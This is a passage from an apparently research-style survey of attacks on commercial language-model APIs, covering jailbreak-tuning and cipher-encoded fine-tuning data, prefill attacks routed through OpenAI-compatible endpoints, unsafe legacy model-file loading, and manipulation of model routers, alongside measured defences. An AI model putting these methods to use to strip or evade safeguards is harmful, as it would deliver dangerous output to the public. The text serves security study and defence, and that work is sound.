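A fine-tuning API can do more damage when the attacker wants to change the model. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training examples more probable. A model refuses harmful requests because earlier safety training made refusals probable, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve that. If the new examples show the model answering requests it would have refused, refusals become less likely, including on topics the examples don't mention.

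Fine-tuning can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites an experiment from 2023 in which ten training examples without openly harmful content led a model to comply with 80.8% of harmful requests.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of commercial fine-tuning services. The team, led from the non-profit FAR.AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions through OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash through Vertex AI, and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock. They also ran a few tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data for harmful content, but Vertex AI did not. In this and other studies, researchers got harmful examples past screening by diluting or disguising them.

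The main experiments used 100 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a detailed answer. In the simplest version, the team trained the model on these examples unchanged. In jailbreak-tuning, they added a jailbreak to the request in each example and to the requests they made after training, so the model learned to comply when a request included that jailbreak. They then asked 60 forbidden questions, and GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

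The most effective jailbreaks for fine-tuning press the model to put helpfulness before refusal. Models trained with them scored 0.8 or more. Without fine-tuning, several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on the plain harmful examples, but at least 0.7 when the team added a harmless instruction about writing style to each example. The team could not explain why such a small change had this effect, which did not appear consistently in tests on two small open models.

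Fine-tuning also did less harm to the models' abilities than jailbreaks often do. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, three of the four main OpenAI models did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Each fine-tuning job on a commercial service took between 1.5 and 4 hours and cost $50 on average.

Jailbreaks that worked better without fine-tuning also tended to work better with it. An attacker could therefore test many jailbreaks cheaply through the ordinary text interface and pay to fine-tune with only the best. Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points for this correlation, especially for strong jailbreaks.

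They conclude that releasing any model for fine-tuning also releases its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards. For the models they tested, the evidence supports the claim that the fine-tuned version stops refusing harmful requests. The claim that it keeps the same abilities is less certain, because MMLU contains ordinary exam questions and the scores for harmful answers didn't measure whether the answers were correct. The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1, is also several generations old.

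### From the laboratory to real misuse

None of these experiments shows whether, or how often, criminals attack fine-tuning services. The researchers stopped once they had scored the replies, whereas a criminal would have to keep using the altered model through the provider's API, under an account the provider could suspend. The researchers did not test whether a provider would notice.

A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence that nobody uses fine-tuning for attacks. According to *Fun-tuning*, its fine-tuning jobs looked the same to Google as legitimate ones, and the attackers ran into no rate limits.

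How much an attacker gains from a commercial fine-tuning service also depends on the alternatives. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without screening. Murphy and colleagues did this with two models of about eight billion weights, and each job took around 15 minutes on specialised chips. A commercial service adds to the danger mainly when its models can do harmful things that open models can't, and the scores in these experiments do not measure that difference.

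### Detecting encoded attacks

Providers usually screen fine-tuning data with a classifier before training starts, and reject a dataset if the classifier flags too much of it. This screening fails if the attacker first teaches the model a code and then supplies the harmful examples in that code, because the classifier doesn't detect the harmful content in the encoded text.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes a defence that operates when someone uses the fine-tuned model. Its experiments used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations as it processes a request. The idea is that a model trained to understand a code has to represent the meaning of an encoded request internally, even if the text looks like nonsense or poetry.

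The team fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some on ordinary tasks and some on harmful data written in one of seven codes. They trained the probe on copies that used four of the codes and tested it on all seven. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each method detected in the three codes left out of the probe's training.

| Method | Code similar to two in training | Code hidden in lines of verse | Code of a new type |
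|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model reading the text | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model checking itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The probe was the only method that caught more than 90% in every column. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of over 99%, but the probe fell short of that on one of the three unseen codes, where the two methods that use a language model as the judge did better. The probe classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly on the copies trained for ordinary tasks.

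A probe trained only on uncoded requests did poorly on unfamiliar codes, but adding one family of codes to its training improved it greatly. The experiments did not include attackers who knew about the probe and tried to defeat it, which is the harder test for any detector. They also left out jailbreak-tuning and a related type of attack in which the model hides information in its choice between harmless phrases.

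### Customers and the closure at OpenAI

Legitimate customers use fine-tuning to make a model follow a fixed format, to teach it specialised material such as protein data, or to train a cheaper model on a better one's replies. The gains are sometimes large. GPT-4o, for example, reached what was then the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. A provider that closes its fine-tuning service blocks these uses as well as the attacks.

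OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in the three steps described earlier, on May 7 and July 2, 2026, and January 6, 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. It may have acted for safety, because few customers used the service, or because the service cost too much to run.

An attacker who opens a new account can no longer use the methods that Murphy and colleagues demonstrated on OpenAI's models. Until January, the attacker would need to control an organisation that can still create fine-tuning jobs. The closure does not affect fine-tuning through other companies.

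It also leaves existing fine-tuned models in service, including any that someone has trained not to refuse. Customers can keep using these models until OpenAI shuts down the base model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, the shutdown date is January 14, 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to create new fine-tuning jobs.

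## Experiments on prefill and compatibility endpoints

Prefill lets the client write the opening of the model's reply. It gives an outsider a simpler way to interfere with a model than fine-tuning or log-probabilities do, because an attack needs no training or search and costs about as much as an ordinary request. Several providers have removed the feature, but removing it from one endpoint doesn't always remove it from the others.

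### Why a model continues words it did not write

A language model keeps no memory between requests. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) explains that an application creates the appearance of a conversation by resending the whole exchange each time, including the model's earlier replies. The serving software joins it into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The model computes the next token from that sequence, which doesn't record who wrote which words. If the client puts text in the model's turn, the model treats it much as it would its own.

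Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe the effect in terms of probabilities. Normally the model draws the first token of its reply from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. If an attacker supplies the first k tokens, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the first token the model gets to choose is the one after them, which it draws from

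P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse in the first few words of its reply to a harmful request. Prefill skips that point by making the model continue a reply that already begins with text agreeing to help, so a refusal is less likely than if the reply were empty. The model can still break off and refuse, and some models often do.

### The earlier finding

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traced the weakness to the chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. Developers train a model to follow the template, but nothing forces the user to. The team tested two kinds of attack on eight models, using 520 harmful instructions from the public collection AdvBench. One removed or replaced the markers. The other extended the user's message into the space reserved for the model's reply, which amounts to prefill.

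Opening every reply with the same short phrase raised the share of harmful replies, as judged by a separate moderation model, from zero to 84.2% on Llama 3, from 2.1% to 83.5% on Gemini Pro and from zero to 24.2% on Claude 3 Opus. When an uncensored model wrote openings to suit each request, the share for Claude 3 Opus rose to 48.1%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested defences on Vicuna, the easiest to break of the four open models in the study. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly did little against supplied openings. Further training on examples of the attacks worked much better, and after 20 passes through the examples, none of the attacks succeeded more than 6.4% of the time. But Vicuna's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. The defence was also tested on the same kinds of attack used in the training, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would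 handle unfamiliar openings.

Later defences are meant to cover a wider range of openings. *INSEP* (2026) describes training with a pool of 86, from formal sentences to headings and numbered steps. At every step, the training program pairs each harmful request with a randomly chosen opening, so that the model doesn't just learn to resist one phrase. The evaluation uses openings from outside the pool. Attackers can also vary the length of an opening. *J-Anchor* (2026) distinguishes short openings from "deep" ones, which run to several sentences or include part of the answer.

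### Six conditions on three newer models

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer. A model might use the reasoning to reconsider, but an attacker might write the reasoning too. Brůna and colleagues tested both possibilities on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, through each developer's own API.

The team sent each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench under six conditions, for a planned total of 1,800 tests. They supplied either no opening for the reply, a fixed phrase of agreement, or a phrase that restated the request, and tested each option with and without harmful reasoning. An uncensored model wrote the reasoning, which laid out a plan for answering the request, and the team ended it with a fixed sentence meant to stop the target from reasoning further. DeepSeek's API has a separate field for client-supplied reasoning. The other two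 APIs don't, so the team put an imitation block of reasoning at the start of the reply.

DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged every reply, without seeing the supplied opening. The table shows the share that it rated as fully harmful.

| Text supplied by the attacker | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
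| Opening that restates the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning and fixed opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Reasoning and restated request | 97% | 76% | 0% |

With about 100 requests per condition, the gap between 78% and 83% could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's rise from 19% to 56% is far too large to be chance. Adding reasoning to an opening helped the attacker on both vulnerable models, even on Gemini, where the reasoning was only an imitation.

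With the fixed opening, DeepSeek began a harmful answer and then broke off in another 22% of tests. Brůna and colleagues suggest that its reasoning may have helped it stop, and that this may be why it resisted openings better than Gemini. But the two models also differ in their training and surrounding software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Google leaves the API's safety filters off by default for Gemini 3, whereas Anthropic's customers can't switch off the safeguards on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table therefore compares the services with their default settings, not just the models. Gemini 3's figures might be lower with the filters on.

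The judge is another weak point, since it was also one of the models under attack. One of the researchers rescored 100 replies by hand and agreed with it on 92, but all 100 came from a single condition on DeepSeek. Nobody checked the Gemini or Claude ratings by hand. The requests also all came from one collection that has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models against it.

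### Why reasoning alone had almost no effect

The harmful reasoning had a large effect when an opening followed it and almost none otherwise. Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where the supplied text stops. The reasoning ended with a complete sentence, and the next sentence could start in many ways, including with a refusal, so the model could still follow its safety training. The openings stopped mid-statement, where the natural next words were the forbidden answer.

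This fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the team did not measure next-token probabilities. The fixed opening also differed from the reasoning in both addressing the user and being unfinished. An opening that agreed to help in a complete sentence would have shown which difference mattered more.

### One model behind two endpoints

When Brůna and colleagues ran their tests, Google's main endpoint for Gemini 3 no longer accepted prefill, but its OpenAI-compatible endpoint still did. All the Gemini results in the table came from the compatible endpoint. On these figures, an attacker whose prefill failed on the main endpoint could send the same opening to the same model through the compatible one and succeed about four times in five.

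| Endpoint | Continues a supplied opening | Has a field for supplied reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, main | No | No |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4, beta | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's own | No | No |

OpenAI's own endpoints start a fresh reply even if the client supplies an opening. Google's compatible endpoint therefore accepted prefilled openings, which the interface it imitates did not. Software written for OpenAI's API would not have needed this feature, at least not to reproduce the behavior of OpenAI's endpoints. Brůna and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's models, so their evidence on OpenAI covers only how its endpoints handle the request.

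The same mismatch appears in llama.cpp, a program that people use to run open models on their own machines. In April 2025, *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API* (matteoserva, 2025) proposed adding prefill support to llama.cpp's OpenAI-compatible interface, and the project's maintainers accepted the change. An interface can therefore be compatible with OpenAI's and still accept requests that OpenAI's rejects.

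Brůna and colleagues reported the attack to the affected providers on May 20, 2026. Google still offers the compatible endpoint, and the example in its *OpenAI compatibility* documentation now uses a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recommends its main API to anyone who does not already use OpenAI's software libraries.

Newer Gemini models may have lost prefill on this route too. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, tells customers who send Gemini requests in OpenAI's format that the last message must not have the assistant role, and that Gemini 3.5 and later will return an error if it does. This is weak evidence of a change at Google, because the error could come from EvoLink's own software. The error warning doesn't cover Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model that the team attacked, so it is unclear whether prefill still works on that model through this route.

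Google Cloud has a separate OpenAI-compatible interface, which Brůna and colleagues did not test. Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists model messages among the supported inputs. This doesn't show whether the interface allows prefill, because every chat application has to send the model its earlier replies.

### The payload and its delivery

Brůna and colleagues borrow from the study of malware the distinction between the payload, here the text that steers the model, and the delivery, the means of getting that text into the conversation. Prefill is one means of delivery. An attacker can also write a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives the model) that requires a reply in a certain form, or fill the conversation with examples of the desired pattern. On some APIs, they can use logit bias, which raises the scores of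 chosen tokens, to push the model toward particular opening words.

Prefill is a stronger route than an instruction to begin in a certain way, because it guarantees that the opening appears, whereas the model may refuse the instruction. Closing prefill therefore makes the attack harder, even though the payload still exists. Brůna and colleagues did not measure how much harder, because they delivered every payload by prefill.

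An attacker who can't prefill the model's next reply can still send a conversation history containing a reply the model never gave, then ask it to continue. Providers can't easily forbid this without changing how chat applications work, because the client normally supplies the history. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports experiments on getting models to reveal hidden objectives. OpenAI's models did not support prefill, so the researchers supplied earlier turns instead, which they describe as the weaker method.

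A provider can check where content came from before treating it as part of the model's own history. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, every reasoning block records which model produced it, and each model reads only its own blocks and those of some other models. This should make it harder to pass off reasoning written elsewhere as Claude's. DeepSeek's field, by contrast, accepted whatever reasoning Brůna and colleagues put in it.

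None of this protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone who runs it controls the whole sequence of tokens. To measure how much that matters, Struppek and colleagues tried 23 types of opening, with five versions of each, on 50 open-weight models. Their main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as successful only if two separate judging models both rated the answer as strongly helpful to someone trying to do harm.

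The single best type of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several other large models. An attacker who tried all the types succeeded on nearly every request for most models, and on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large models compared. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

Trying 115 openings gives an attacker 115 chances, so repetition alone could explain some of this success. To check, the team also sent each request 115 times without an opening. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K2 Thinking still refused most requests, so most of the success against them came from the openings. DeepSeek-R1, however, gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests through repetition alone.

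### What removing prefill costs

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefill for skipping introductory remarks, formatting replies as data such as JSON or XML, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic now documents an error for requests that end with a partial reply on models that don't support prefill. Agno, a company that makes software for building AI agents, identifies those models as Claude 4.6 and later in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

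Anthropic's reason for the change is unclear. Security is a plausible one, and Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic already evaluates its models for susceptibility to prefill. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted prefill in their tests, resisted prefill attacks better than any other model they tested. Removing the feature from that model would have prevented very few harmful replies, at least on AdvBench's requests.

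Developers who used prefill to get valid JSON can use Anthropic's *structured outputs* instead. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields the reply must contain, and Claude returns JSON that matches it. This can be more reliable than prefilling the first bracket, which doesn't guarantee that the rest will be valid. Structured outputs don't help developers who used prefill to set the tone of a story or make the model continue from an exact phrase. They have to ask for this in the instructions, which the model may not follow exactly.

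The change also broke software whose developers may not have realized they were using prefill. Agno found that requests failed silently or went out malformed when a conversation happened to end with the model's turn. Its fix adds a short user message to the end of such conversations. In June 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, posted a complaint titled *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, which shows a request failing with the prefill error. The user put the failure rate at over 70% and could not tell whether Anthropic or Google had caused the problem.

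These complaints also suggest that Anthropic's removal applies more widely than Google's did. Agno found that the newer models refused prefill on Anthropic's API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, by cormierjohn, describes a customer of the data company Databricks getting the same error for Claude Opus 4.7 from its Anthropic-compatible endpoint. The restriction seems to apply to the model whichever of these hosts serves it, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. An attacker could still use an older Claude model that accepts prefill, as long as one remains in service.

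### Models that notice supplied text

A provider could keep prefill if its models could recognise supplied words and ignore them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models can do this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used questions about harmless preferences, such as independent or big-budget video games, because a model that refuses to continue a harmful reply may be reacting to the content without noticing that someone else wrote it. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven wordings.

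The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejected, either in its reasoning, at the start of its reply or in an earlier turn. They checked whether the model's final answer returned to its usual preference, then asked it whether anyone had inserted text on its behalf.

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might insert text also raised detection, but it led them to mistake more of their own text for insertions.

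Recognising inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. When text was inserted at the start of its reply, Opus 4.5 followed it but later identified it as foreign in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual answer without identifying the inserted text. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while a clash with their usual preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

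An attacker could exploit the models' reliance on style, because models were less likely to flag inserted text that imitated their own earlier replies. Opus 4.5 also sometimes based its answer on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its detection rate. Models rarely mentioned inserted text unless someone asked. In a test with ordinary conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

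Brůna and colleagues suggest that awareness of this kind may help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted their attacks. Their results don't show this, because they never asked the model who had written the opening. Haiku may just have recognised a harmful answer and stopped, regardless of who had started it. That ability would be more useful to a provider worried about misuse, because it would still work when the supplied text matched the model's own style perfectly.

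### Old model files that bypass safe loading

Compatibility can also undo a safeguard on a user's own computer. Researchers and companies share trained models as files, and some formats can carry program code as well as weights. Someone who loads a malicious file may unknowingly run the attacker's code.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has an option called safe mode that blocks code embedded in a model file. Safe mode checked files in the current format, but Keras also loads an older format, HDF5, so that people can keep using models they saved years ago. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files and gave no warning. An attacker could therefore bypass safe mode by saving a malicious model in the older format, without changing the victim's settings.

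They found a similar fault in Skops, a library for sharing models built with the popular machine learning toolkit scikit-learn. Skops doesn't load any components from its own file format that the user hasn't approved. But one of its functions, which prepares a description of a model for publication, silently switched to an older loader if the file was not in the Skops format. The older loader could run any code in the file. Skops identified the format from the file's contents instead of its name, so a malicious file could carry the usual Skops extension.

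Keras fixed the problem by extending safe mode to HDF5, so the same restrictions now apply to both formats. Skops kept the older loader, but it now runs only if the user explicitly allows it. The Keras fix protects people who never read the documentation, though it can block an old model that legitimately contains code. The Skops fix still lets such models load, but the user has to judge whether a file is safe. Digregorio and colleagues recommend that developers make insecure old options opt-in wherever possible and warn users clearly about the risk.

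Google's security team at first declined to fix the Keras fault, which affected the users who had turned safe mode on. The team said it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the fault after the researchers contacted them separately. Users seem to have trusted safe mode more than Google's security team did. Digregorio and colleagues showed model-loading code to a small sample of 53 people who had shared or loaded models. When safe mode was off, 83% were concerned that the file might run an attacker's code, but 15% were when it was on.

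Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, scans uploaded files. Its scanners marked the researchers' test files for both faults as unsafe, though the researchers had not tried to disguise the files. The scanners also marked a harmless Keras model as unsafe because it contained a small piece of custom code, and users may learn to ignore the label after seeing false warnings like that.

Neither repair helps someone who still runs an older version of the library. After Keras released version 3.9 with important security fixes in 2025, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. Download counts are a rough measure, because automated systems fetch the same version repeatedly, but they suggest that many users were slow to upgrade.

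## Tests of older versions and of routing between models

Users can often request an older version of a model by name. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, remains available as a legacy model, according to Dubach (2026), although Anthropic now recommends Opus 5.5 for most work. This helps an attacker only if older versions are easier to attack, and tests from 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results on whether they are. Some products choose the model for the user, and an attacker may try to influence that choice.

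### Old and new versions on the same tests

In some comparisons, the newer model resists attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their prompt injections, the attacks succeeded far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted prompt injection significantly better than Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* (2026).

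The same article reports that Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks clearly tied to crime when it operated a simulated computer through a graphical interface, but refused the same tasks outside that interface. Opus 4.6 behaved the same way, so an attacker who fails with a new model in one interface may succeed with it in another.

In other comparisons, the older model was harder to break. The persuasion attack described earlier succeeded 18 times as often on Claude Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and the third of Mitra's four Gemma generations was the easiest to break. In August 2025 CyberScoop reported that, within five days of GPT-5's release, outside researchers had found weaknesses in it that developers had already patched in older models.

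A fixed weakness can return in a later model because the fix doesn't automatically carry over. If the developer fixed it through training, a successor built on a new base model needs that training again. If the fix was a system prompt written for the old model, the new model may respond to it differently.

### SPLX's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

One of the most lopsided results in favour of an older model came from SPLX, a company that sells security testing and protection for AI systems. SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) the day after GPT-5's release. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o with no system prompt, with a short generic safety prompt, and with a prompt from SPLX's own "hardening" product. The table shows the overall scores and two of the categories that contribute to them, where higher scores are better. "Security" covers jailbreaks,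 prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and "safety" covers harmful content and misuse.

| System prompt | Model | Overall | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.3 | 13.6 |
| None | GPT-4o | 29 | 82.0 | 20.1 |
| Basic | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.4 | 94.5 |
| Hardened | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Hardened | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.4 | 97.6 |

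GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 in all three conditions, but the system prompt mattered more than the model. GPT-4o's overall score was 68 points higher with the hardened prompt than with no prompt, while the largest gap between the two models under the same prompt was 42 points. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o did worse overall than GPT-5 did with either prompt.

The relevant row depends on the attacker. An attacker who buys API access controls the system prompt and can leave it out, so the scores to compare are 29 and 11, both poor. The widely repeated figures of 97 and 55 apply to an outsider attacking an application whose developer has installed SPLX's prompt.

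Some of the scores are hard to explain. Adding the basic safety prompt lowered GPT-4o's security score from 82.0 to 52.4. On GPT-5, the hardened prompt lowered the overall score by two points, even though the simple average of the four category scores rose from 61 to 69. SPLX must therefore weight the categories unequally, but it doesn't give the weights. United Nations University took the score of 55 to mean that GPT-5 failed 45% of the tests, but SPLX doesn't define its score as a share of tests passed. The overall score also covers behavior that has little to do with misuse, such as whether the model promotes a competitor's products.

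SPLX also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It published a result in which its own prompt failed to improve GPT-5's overall score, but it recommended adding runtime filters, which it also sells. The test gives some evidence that GPT-5 was easier to attack than GPT-4o at launch. It does not show how much easier, or whether this was still true after any later changes by OpenAI.

### Why comparisons disagree

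Two versions of a model have usually had different safety training, and the provider may also have put different classifiers around them. Suppose an old model produces forbidden output in 20% of attacks, and a classifier blocks nine-tenths of that output. A tester who attacks it through the API will measure a success rate of 2%. A new model that has no classifier and produces forbidden output in 5% of attacks will look worse, but anyone who can reach the old model through a host without the classifier will succeed 20% of the time.

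The choice of attacks can also favour one version. Developers can train a new model against published attacks, so testing with only those attacks may make it look safer than it is. Attacks also tend to work best on the version they were developed on, which probably exaggerated Gemini 3 Pro's advantage in Dziemian and colleagues' replay. In a fairer test, attackers have the same time and money to develop new attacks against each version, with the same system prompt. Where the provider allows it, testers can run the test with the classifiers on and then off, to separate the model's own resistance from the protection the classifiers add.

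Even a fair test may be a poor guide to attacks of a different kind. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They picked the model with the lowest rate of harmful replies in some categories, then checked it on categories they had left out. On average, the chosen model gave harmful replies to 11.3% of requests in the left-out categories. In each group of left-out categories, at least one other model gave none, but nobody could have identified it without seeing those results.

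The least harmful model in the pool also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A comparison that reports only attack success can therefore make a model look better just because it refuses more requests of all kinds.

### How a router chooses a model

A company that offers both a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one can save money by sending easy requests to the weak one. A router gives each request q a score s(q) for how much it needs the strong model, then sends it to the strong model if s(q) ≥ τ, where τ is a set threshold, and to the weak one otherwise. With τ = 0.24, for instance, a request to translate a greeting might score 0.10 and go to the weak model, while a request for a mathematical proof might score 0.40 and go to the strong one. The operator sets the threshold by scoring a sample of typical requests and choosing the value that sends the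 desired share to each model.

Most research on attacking routers uses four open-source designs from the RouteLLM project. The first looks up similar past questions for which people had compared the two models' answers. The second learns a set of numbers for each model and each question, and uses them to predict how good each model's answer will be. The third is a small classifier that predicts which model will answer better, and the fourth is a language model trained to grade the question's difficulty.

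All four base their scores on text that the user writes, so the wording of a request can change which model answers it. The router also has to be much cheaper to run than the strong model, or it would save no money. This limits how carefully it can check for attempts to manipulate it.

### Pushing requests to the stronger model

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) searched for text that would push almost any request over the threshold. Their program started with a short string of identical tokens. At each step it tried random replacements for one token and kept whichever gave the highest router score. The resulting strings were mostly gibberish, but users could put the same string in front of many different requests.

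When the attackers could calculate the router's scores, the strings moved 73% to 100% of requests from the weak model to the strong one, depending on the router and the type of question. The strong model generally ignored the gibberish and answered the question. Attackers who had to practise on a different router and made a new string for each request moved 11% to 100% of requests.

The team also tried the strings on commercial routing services, using 72 open-ended questions. On Unify, 79% to 91% of the requests that would have gone to the weak model went to GPT-4o instead, which raised the average cost by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, the range was only 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, some strings sent every request to GPT-4o, while others had no effect. Instructions in ordinary English to treat the request as difficult did not work well on the open-source routers.

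An attacker might use this method to get a better model than they have paid for, or to run up another company's bill. Someone seeking forbidden output may instead want to reach a less capable model with weaker safeguards. Shafran and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether rerouting helps an attacker evade safeguards.

### Pushing harmful requests to the weaker model

A year later, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested this on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, as the weak one. Their 250 test prompts consisted of 50 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in four versions disguised by known jailbreak methods. A classifier rated GPT-4o's replies harmful for 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral's for 76%. The team set each router's threshold so that about half the harmful prompts went to each model,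 then tried to send more of them to Mixtral.

The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply. For the middle column, the attackers used the router's scores to search for a string, as Shafran and colleagues had. For the last column, a language model wrote readable text to make the request look simple.

| Router | No manipulation | String found using the router's scores | Readable text |
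|---|---|---|---|
| Learned numbers for models and questions | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similar past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Small classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Language model as grader | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The attack worked very well on one router, moderately on two, and backfired slightly on the fourth when the attackers used a string. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding strange text tends to make a request look more complex, which makes the router more likely to choose the strong model. This may be why it was generally harder to push requests to the weak model than to the strong one.

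The procedure for writing the readable text used scores from the same four routers that the team then attacked, although the team describes this method as needing no access to the router. Needing no access would make it the most worrying method, but an outsider would have to use other routers as substitutes and might do worse.

Almost all of the attack's effect came from changing which model answered. If a share w of requests goes to the weak model, the expected share of harmful replies is

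w × p_weak + (1 − w) × p_strong,

where each p is the rate for that model alone. In the most successful attack, 96.2% of requests went to Mixtral, so the formula gives 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%, almost exactly the measured rate. Rerouting can therefore never do much better than using the weak model directly. Someone who can already call that model by name gains nothing by tricking the router, except perhaps a lower chance of attracting attention. Router manipulation is more useful when a product offers the weak model only through the router.

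The danger also depends on how much more often the weak model gives harmful replies than the strong one, a gap of 65.6 percentage points in this test. If the weak model gave harmful replies 12% of the time and the strong one 10%, an attacker with complete control of the router could raise the rate by at most two points. Mixtral and GPT-4o come from different developers and are both several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence about routers that choose between two current models with similar safety training.

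Harmful requests can reach the weak model without any manipulation. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), most of the plain harmful requests from the AdvBench collection went to the weak model, Mistral 7B, and only a few to GPT-4o. Mistral complied with all of them, while GPT-4o complied with none. The requests probably went to Mistral because the router sorts requests by difficulty rather than danger, and a harmful request can be short and easy to understand. Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not show this imbalance because they set the thresholds to split the harmful requests evenly. An operator would normally set the thresholds using ordinary requests.

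### Detecting manipulated requests

A simple defence is to use a small language model to measure how unusual a request's text is, and reject the most unusual requests. In Shafran and colleagues' test on one router, this filter caught 97% of manipulated requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they changed their search for manipulative strings to favour more natural text, the filter caught none, and the strings still worked nearly as well on the router.

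Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on examples of normal and manipulated requests. In their tests, it caught 100% of existing rerouting attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests. Those attacks were not designed to evade this detector, so its performance may not hold up any better than the first filter's did.

An operator can also make rerouting less useful to attackers by applying the same safety filter to every model's output. An attacker can still reach the weaker model, but its harmful replies then have to pass the filter. The filter raises the cost of each request, which reduces the savings from routing.

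### The PROMISQROUTE claim

On August 19, 2025, twelve days after GPT-5's release, the security company Adversa AI announced that a few words could get around ChatGPT's safeguards by steering its router. The idea was plausible because GPT-5 in ChatGPT switched automatically between a quick model and a slower one that reasoned at length.

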